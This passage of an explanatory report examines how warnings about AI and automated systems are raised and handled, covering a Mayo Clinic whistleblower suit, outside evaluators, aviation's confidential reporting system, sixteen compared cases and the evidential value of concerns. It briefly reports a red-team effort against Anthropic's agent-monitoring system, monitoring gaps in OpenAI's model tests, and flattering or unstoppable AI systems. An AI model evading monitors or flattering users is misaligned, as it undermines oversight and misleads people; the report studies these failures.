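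| February 2025 | She reported her concerns to the legal department, and Mayo then excluded her from projects and reduced her authority |
| April 2025 | Mayo put her on a performance improvement plan because she was a "poor cultural fit" |
| September 2025 | When she returned from medical leave, Mayo told her that a restructuring had eliminated her position |
| 1 December 2025 | Her employment ended after she had applied for 15 internal jobs and received one interview |

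She also alleges that the developers of MAYA, Mayo's AI assistant, misrepresented patient outcomes and deleted unfavourable data. Legal Reader, citing Minnesota Public Radio, reports that ten other whistleblower complaints raised similar concerns, including an attempt to play down a 67 per cent error rate. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing which errors the study counted. Similar complaints would make her concern more credible, but they would not show why Mayo dismissed her.

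Mayo said it was committed to responsible AI with privacy, security and transparency throughout, and declined to comment on the litigation. It has asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Paubox's *Mayo Clinic sued over AI privacy concerns*.

Eto is suing under the False Claims Act, the Americans with Disabilities Act and the Family and Medical Leave Act, none of which is about AI. The False Claims Act punishes fraud against the federal government and protects employees who try to stop it. To use it, Eto needs to connect her warnings to false claims for public money, for instance in federally funded research. A warning that a tool was unsafe might not be enough. She could win on the other two claims without the court deciding anything about Mayo's AI.

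She would also have to prove Mayo's motive. Minnesota is in the Eighth Circuit, one of the federal appeals regions. Ropes & Gray (2016) describes an earlier case there, in which a doctor said Mayo had dismissed him for reporting unlicensed care and unlawful billing. The appeals court confirmed that an employee must show that the protected reports motivated the employer. In Iowa, also in the Eighth Circuit, a judge dismissed another hospital director's suit because she had not offered enough facts to show that retaliation was the "sole basis" for her dismissal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge dismisses former director's retaliation suit against MercyOne*.

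| | False Claims Act in the Eighth Circuit | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What the employee must prove | The report was the sole reason for the punishment | The report was a contributing factor |
| What the employer must then do | Give a legitimate reason, which the employee can try to show is false | Prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway |

If an employer cut a department and included one manager in the cuts partly because the concerns she reported had annoyed executives, she would probably lose under the stricter test, since the restructuring was also a reason. Under SB 53, she would have met her burden, and the employer would have to prove that it would have included her anyway. Eto cannot use SB 53, because it does not apply to a Minnesota hospital system that has not trained a frontier model.

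The timing helps her case, since the performance plan came about two months after her report to the legal department. It isn't conclusive, because an employer may already have been unhappy with someone's work when she complained. Her most damaging allegation is that an AI engineering director told her that her supervisors had issued "marching orders" to get rid of her. If the director's testimony or an email confirms this, she would have direct evidence that the supervisors intended to remove her, though not necessarily of why. Records of the restructuring could show whether Mayo eliminated comparable jobs held by people who had not complained.

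*AI in Healthcare* (2025), a briefing by the law firm K&L Gates, warned employers to expect more of these disputes as hospitals adopt AI. Even if Eto wins, the verdict would come years after her first warning and might not end the use of the disputed tools.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

An evaluator from another organisation does not depend on the AI company for a career, but the company can still deny access. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR staff employee-like access, but this excludes the designs of its models, which it considers too likely to leak. Hindustan Times reports that METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings from its own trial.

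*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes a formal procedure for evaluators to escalate serious findings in stages, from a senior safety employee up to the government. That employee would be formally accountable for the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would then go to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months and disclose whether redactions affected their conclusions. The company would have to publish which recommendations it planned to adopt.

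Publishing their findings gives evaluators some power that most employees lack, because outsiders can see when a company leaves a problem unfixed for several months. However, SB 53 does not protect evaluation organisations from retaliation, so an evaluator would have no claim under that law if a developer ended its access after an awkward report. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party of their choice to audit their compliance every year.

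### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974 a Trans World Airlines jet descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning to other airlines.

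The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots hesitated to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the programme in 1976. The FAA still pays for the programme, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and flight attendants can send NASA descriptions of unsafe events or conditions. NASA's analysts read each report and may call the reporter for details. They remove names and other identifying information, and return the identifying slip to the reporter as proof of filing. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or another organisation that can correct it. Many of the anonymised reports go into a public database, where airlines can look for problems their own crews have not yet encountered.

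FAA rules prevent the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, except when they concern an accident or a crime. Someone who unintentionally broke a rule and filed a report within ten days can usually also avoid a fine or suspension if they meet certain other conditions. This gives pilots a reason to report their own mistakes. By contrast, a third of the nurses in the Black Book survey said working with AI had made them less willing to report near misses.

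A similar system could collect reports of events that device rules and the EU's definition of a serious incident leave out. If Hart's near miss had gone into a shared database, hospitals with the same sepsis software could have checked whether their protocols also treated an alert as an order. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which had no formal process for recording faults in its chat tools, could have looked for patterns in the reports.

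A reporting system like NASA's would be harder to run for AI developers than for airlines. Airlines use similar aircraft and procedures, so a report can be useful to all of them even after NASA removes the names. At an AI company, only five people might know about a test, and removing their names would not hide who had reported it. An outside body would also need permission to receive details the company considers trade secrets. Even in aviation, NASA cannot ground an aircraft or change a procedure, so a hazard remains until the FAA, an airline or a manufacturer responds to the alert.

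## How the cases compare, and how much a warning proves

The table compares sixteen warnings about AI and other automated systems, from Robodebt in 2014 to GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026.

| Case | Who noticed | Evidence | Whom they told | Answer | Time until harm or correction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test cars, 2018 | Robbie Miller, a manager | Damage counts and an earlier near miss | Executives and lawyers | No known reply | Death 5 days after his email, 4 months after the near miss | Leaked email; federal crash inquiry |
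| Cruise robotaxis, 2023 | San Francisco firefighters | 55 incidents by August | City and state officials | State expanded the service | Serious injury 8 weeks later, from a different fault | Fire department reports; Cruise disputes some |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | Austin's school district | Video from the buses | Waymo, then the federal regulator | Software recall, no pause | Illegal passes 8 weeks after the update | Video and the district's counts |
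| Robodebt, 2014–2019 | Government lawyers, then Colleen Taylor | The law; case files | Senior officials | Briefings changed, averaging stayed | 5 years to correction | Royal commission |
| Sepsis alert, Nevada | Adam Hart, a nurse | A catheter he could see | Charge nurse | Order to proceed, until a physician stepped in | Immediate correction | Mainly Hart's account |
| BioButton, UC Davis | Melissa Beebe, a nurse | Knowledge of how strokes develop | Managers, under a union contract | Few clear answers, later withdrawal | About a year | Beebe and the hospital, who give different reasons |
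| Timpani, HCA | Nurses | Their own shifts | Managers, a central team, their union | HCA denies the danger | No known correction | Interviews, many with union members |
| Chat tools, Veterans Affairs, 2026 | Inspector general | No process for tracking errors | Head of the health system | Agreement and action plans | 5 months to formal recommendations | Official review |
| naviHealth, 2021 | Case managers | Patients' treatment needs | Supervisors | Advice to keep documenting | No known correction | Internal documents; mostly anonymous staff |
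| Army command system, 2025 | Gabriele Chiulli, authorising official | Security assessment | The Army, in a formal memo | Repairs | Days or weeks for most faults, by the Army's account | The memo; no published outside retest |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Officials rechecking a report | The report's origin in a chatbot | Not public | No boarding | Correction with aircraft in the air | Four anonymous people |
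| Claude and the US military | Anthropic | Knowledge of its own model | Defence officials | Sanctions | No known harm from the disputed uses | Court findings and emails |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Expert testers | A feeling that the model was off | Colleagues at OpenAI | Release | Rollback within days | OpenAI's account |
| Violent ChatGPT user, 2025 | Reviewers | The user's messages | Company leaders | Ban, but no call to police | Eight deaths 8 months later | Anonymous staff; OpenAI confirms part |
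| OpenAI's model tests, 2026 | Two employees | Gaps in monitoring | Senior executives | Release schedule came first | Break-in some months later | Emails seen by a newspaper |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI researchers | Not public | Not public | No release | Correction before release | OpenAI's announcement |

### Deadlines, targets and divided responsibility

Corrections came fastest when someone with authority learned of a problem while a single act was still pending. A physician changed one patient's treatment, officials held back one boarding party, and OpenAI withheld one release. None of them had to concede that a whole programme was faulty. Ending Robodebt took a court case and meant giving up billions in budgeted savings.

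OpenAI's executives, in their answer to the two employees, are the only people in the table who gave a deadline as the reason. In the other cases it is harder to tell whether deadlines played a role. Uber's managers were preparing a ride for their chief executive when Miller wrote, but there is no evidence that this influenced the people who received his email. The officials who stopped the boarding did so in wartime, under more time pressure than anyone at Uber.

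NaviHealth is the only organisation in the table known to have scored staff on how closely patients' stays matched the software's prediction. Its documents show how a target can discourage objections, but one case can't show that such targets are common. Robodebt's savings goal did not stop Taylor from writing her emails, but it seems to have given the more senior people who read them a reason to carry on.

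The gap between the organisation that builds a system and the one that uses it explains less than one might expect. Uber, naviHealth, OpenAI and Australia's Department of Human Services had each developed the system they ran, so they could have changed it without asking a supplier. The gap mattered more to people outside both organisations, such as San Francisco's firefighters and Austin's school district, who had no authority over the car companies and depended on regulators. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the developer and the deployer each thought it should have the final say.

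### Judgements without a number

OpenAI had to weigh the GPT-4o testers' vague impression against favourable test results. NASA's managers faced a similar choice before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers warned about the low temperatures before launch but did not have enough data to persuade managers that flying was unsafe.

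A doubt can also concern something the available numbers do not measure. Ehsan and colleagues studied cancer specialists whose usual radiation dose charts improved and whose confidence rose, but one participant said, "I've no idea why the AI suggested it, but I accept it anyway." The remark was about the clinician's own judgement, which the charts did not track.

Including numbers in a warning did not guarantee a better response. Uber's executives, California's regulators and Waymo all received counts or video, and the cars kept running. Numbers make a concern easier to check, but somebody still has to decide that the risk is worse than stopping.

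### Research on speaking up

People who noticed a fault and kept quiet are missing from the table. The best-known research on why some people speak up and others don't is by Amy Edmondson of Harvard. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she studied teams at an office-furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. She defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking for help. Members rated statements such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you". They also rated how often the team sought feedback, discussed errors and looked for better ways of working, which Edmondson called learning behaviour.

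A total of 427 people from 51 teams answered. Differences in psychological safety accounted for about 63 per cent of the variation between teams in learning behaviour. Part of that fit may arise because the same people answered both sets of questions, so Edmondson also asked managers outside each team, who received its work, to rate its learning behaviour. Psychological safety still accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in their ratings. The managers also gave higher ratings to the work of teams that reported more learning behaviour.

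Psychological safety differed markedly between teams in the same company. It was higher where teams had the information and resources they needed, and probably also where the leader coached them. Edmondson had seen similar differences in an earlier study of hospital teams. In one hospital, a nurse said she was never afraid to tell the nurse manager about a drug error, while a nurse on another team said "You get put on trial!" A company-wide policy on raising concerns may therefore do little to reassure someone whose supervisor punishes bad news.

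The furniture study has limits as a guide to AI. It covered one company at one time, so it cannot show whether feeling safe leads teams to discuss errors or discussing errors without trouble leads them to feel safe. It also measured behaviour within and around teams, whereas most concerns in the table failed after leaving the team. Miller and Taylor, for example, both spoke up, and their messages reached senior people.

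Later surveys suggest that many people expect little from speaking up. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 123 software practitioners had come across ethical issues in their own products. Only 61 per cent felt that colleagues valued their opinions on these issues. A quarter rarely or never felt able to intervene, and 19 per cent rarely or never raised the issues with someone more senior. Women were more likely than men to raise them. The survey covered software in general, so it may not describe teams that build AI.

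Executives may be too optimistic about how comfortable staff are raising concerns about AI. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey of 2,400 executives and employees in which 90 per cent of the executives believed that staff were comfortable doing so. Executives are poorly placed to judge this, since they don't hear the doubts of employees who stay silent. The trade-press article is weak evidence for the exact percentage.

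Researchers have begun to apply Edmondson's idea to AI. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* defines psychological safety as nurses' sense that they can question, override or report an AI triage recommendation without blame. But the study measured whether nurses intended to use the system. A hospital also needs to know whether nurses who feel safe report more faults, and whether anyone fixes them.

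### How organisations come to accept a known fault

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *System Effects* compares the loss of the space shuttle Challenger with that of Columbia in 2003, drawing on the official reports and on her own work for the board that investigated Columbia. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in Challenger's booster rockets on earlier flights, and foam had broken off and struck the shuttle on flights before Columbia's last. Both problems were widely known at NASA, so silence does not explain the disasters. Engineers and managers had repeatedly judged the problems safe to fly with, a process Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance.

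She describes how the evidence misled them. Sometimes a flight had less damage than the one before, which convinced engineers they had fixed the fault. Other damage came from conditions so unusual that nobody expected them again. Eventually the damage became so frequent that it seemed normal for the shuttle. Each safe return strengthened that belief, and the launch schedule left no time to thoroughly study a problem the shuttle appeared to tolerate. NASA did halt flights for faults it regarded as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct.

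Every launch went through a four-level review designed to challenge risk assessments, but the senior reviewers relied on the project teams' own engineering analysis, and those teams had already accepted the damage. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because the organisation's design hid how serious the problem was even though nobody concealed the facts.

Two of the AI cases resemble Vaughan's account of NASA. Uber staff told Miller that near-crashes happened all the time, and OpenAI's responders let a hacking test continue after tracing an alarm to it. Robodebt mostly does not fit, because officials deliberately kept the legal objection out of briefings, and Vaughan found no such concealment at NASA. The Ombudsman's reliance on a department secretary's assurance is closer to what she calls structural secrecy.

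Vaughan's history also casts doubt on the common remedy of creating a safety office. After Challenger, a presidential commission told NASA to create one with direct authority over all of the agency's safety staff. NASA did so, but safety staff at each space centre still reported to that centre's director and were funded by the activities they were supposed to check. When Columbia broke up 17 years later, investigators found much the same weaknesses.

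### What studies of AI incidents can show

*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) is a large study that starts from incidents rather than from employees. The researchers used a language model to pick out the workplace incidents among 1,256 entries in the AI Incident Database, and could match 214 of those to ordinary job tasks, such as drafting legal documents. For each task, they had asked both workers and developers which of two opposite traits an AI system should have, for example practical or imaginative.

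The language model then used news reports to classify each incident by whether the system had shown the trait workers did not want, and whether the incident would still have happened without that trait. By this test, a mismatch with workers' wishes contributed to 179 of the 214 incidents, or 84 per cent. The most common mismatch was a "basic" system where workers wanted a precise one. For about three-quarters of the mismatched tasks, the developers surveyed had preferred the trait that workers rejected.

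The finding fits the complaints of nurses and case managers who thought a system ignored what mattered in their work. One of the study's incidents involved software that made decisions about dispatching field technicians. Engineers there said "the automation team was unable to turn off the bot", even when a person could see it was wrong.

The 84 per cent does not measure the risk that an ill-suited system will fail, because every system in the sample had already failed, and workers probably also dislike many systems that never make the news. The researchers checked the model's answers against their own and found close agreement, but they too knew that each system had failed, which makes it easy to conclude that it was not precise enough. The developers in the survey may not have built these systems, so the study cannot establish who was to blame in a particular case.

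Overly polite systems caused almost none of the incidents. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues warn against being reassured by this, because harm from a flattering system may take time to appear and may never become news. The database would therefore contain little to support an employee who had warned about that kind of fault.

### Warnings that never become public

The cases in the table with the worst outcomes tend to have better evidence. A death or a lawsuit brings investigators who can demand internal email, while newspapers have little reason to publish a warning about a system that went on to work well.

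Official reporting systems have a related weakness. *Beyond the report* examined 400 consecutive incident reports from one maternity service, along with interviews with clinicians there. It concluded that the design of the form, the workplace culture and each person's sense of the risk in reporting all affect what gets written down. Edmondson's research on hospital teams suggests that a simple count could mislead, because a ward where nurses discuss drug errors openly may file more reports than a more dangerous ward where nurses hide them.

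These gaps matter because people who find a warning in the files after a disaster often conclude that the organisation should have known. That conclusion would be strong if staff seldom wrote such warnings about harmless systems, so testing it requires knowing how often they did.

### A worked example with 400 systems

Suppose an organisation runs 400 automated systems, four of which will cause serious harm over the next few years. Staff have written down concerns about 90 per cent of those four and 30 per cent of the other 396. These figures are invented, and the percentages are averages over many such organisations. The method is the same as for sepsis alerts, with written concerns in place of alerts.

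| | Written concern | No written concern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will cause serious harm | 3.6 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Will not | 118.8 | 277.2 | 396 |
| Total | 122.4 | 277.6 | 400 |
| Chance of serious harm | 2.9% | 0.14% | 1% |

An inquiry into the four disasters would find that nearly every system involved had a concern on file. But the managers who received the concerns had about 122 such files, and about 119 of those systems would never do serious harm. A concern is real evidence, because it raises the estimated chance of serious harm from 1 per cent to 2.9 per cent, but a system with a concern on file is still very likely to be safe.

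Publicity can make warnings look much more accurate than that. Suppose the public learns of every warning about the harmful systems but only one in 50 warnings about the others. It would then hear of about six warnings, and 60 per cent of them would have come true.

A small chance of harm can still justify pausing a system. If a pause always prevents the harm, pausing every system with a concern takes 122.4 pauses to prevent 3.6 harms, or 34 pauses for each harm. Pausing is therefore worthwhile, on average, if the harm is more than about 34 times as bad as a pause. For a system chosen without looking at the file, the harm would have to be 100 times as bad. If pauses prevented the harm only half the time, the 34 would double to 68.

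A week without test drives is a small loss compared with a death, so Uber's executives could have had good reason to pause even if they thought Miller was probably exaggerating. Pausing a sepsis alert is a harder decision, because if the alert catches patients whom staff would otherwise miss, the pause may also lead to deaths.

The result depends heavily on how often staff worry about systems that turn out to be harmless. The next table changes only that figure.

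| Harmless systems with a written concern | Chance of harm after a concern | Pausing pays if the harm costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.3% | 12 times the pause |
| 30% | 2.9% | 34 times the pause |
| 60% | 1.5% | 67 times the pause |
| 90% | 1.0% | 100 times the pause |

In the last row staff write concerns about harmful and harmless systems equally often, so a concern carries no information.

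A concern is also stronger evidence if it includes something a colleague could check, such as a payslip, a video or the name of an unmonitored test. Suppose 60 per cent of the harmful systems, but only 3 per cent of the others, have such a concern raised about them. The concern would then raise the estimated chance of harm to about 17 per cent, and pausing would be worthwhile if the harm were more than six times as bad as the pause. Two colleagues who reach the same doubt separately provide stronger evidence than one, though colleagues often talk to each other first.

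A manager can also investigate before deciding whether to pause. Suppose a review costs a tenth as much as a pause, recognises every harmful system and clears 90 per cent of the harmless ones. Reviewing all 122 concerns and pausing the 15 or so systems that remain would cost about as much as 28 pauses and prevent the same 3.6 harms. This would be worthwhile if each harm cost only about eight times as much as a pause. These assumptions are favourable, since real reviews miss some harmful systems.

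A failure to look into a concern is usually easier to criticise than a failure to stop. The claim that officials should have known is strong for Robodebt, where they had written legal advice and years to seek more. It is weaker for the Uber executives who received Miller's email, because they had only days to act on it.

### Records that would replace the invented figures

An organisation that wanted real figures would have to keep records of systems that never caused trouble, as well as those that did. It would need:

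- a list of every system in use, with the date it started and how many people it affects;
- every concern in its original words, with the date, the evidence and the recipient;
- the answer, who gave it and why;
- near misses and serious harms over the same fixed period for every system, whether or not anyone had complained about it;
- the cost of each review and each pause, and what it found.

Liu and colleagues suggest tracking near misses, overrides and recovery time alongside productivity. They note that reviewing overrides can show whether users are correcting the model or the system is creating needless friction. Somebody should also grade each concern for detail and seriousness when it arrives, because a person who already knows which system failed tends to find the warnings about it clearer than they seemed at the time.

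If an organisation pauses a system, it can't observe whether the system would have hurt anyone. It could partly solve this by running the paused system on recorded cases without acting on its output, much as Uber replayed the Tempe crash with newer software. That would test the software's decisions but not how people would have responded to them.

One organisation would rarely have enough disasters for a reliable estimate. If all four harmful systems had a concern on file, the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 100 per cent. Several organisations could pool their records or count near misses, which are more common. Counting near misses, however, would depend even more on staff being willing to report. An anonymous survey with questions like Edmondson's would help show whether a department with few reported concerns has safe systems or frightened employees.

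*Call on AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, a campaign post, says that many companies in other industries release statistics on what happened to internal reports. It quotes an AI company insider who expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" for using the official channel. If AI companies published how many concerns they received, how many they reviewed and how many led to a change, employees could compare that expectation with their company's record. A count of firings would not be enough, since the insider was worried about milder punishments.
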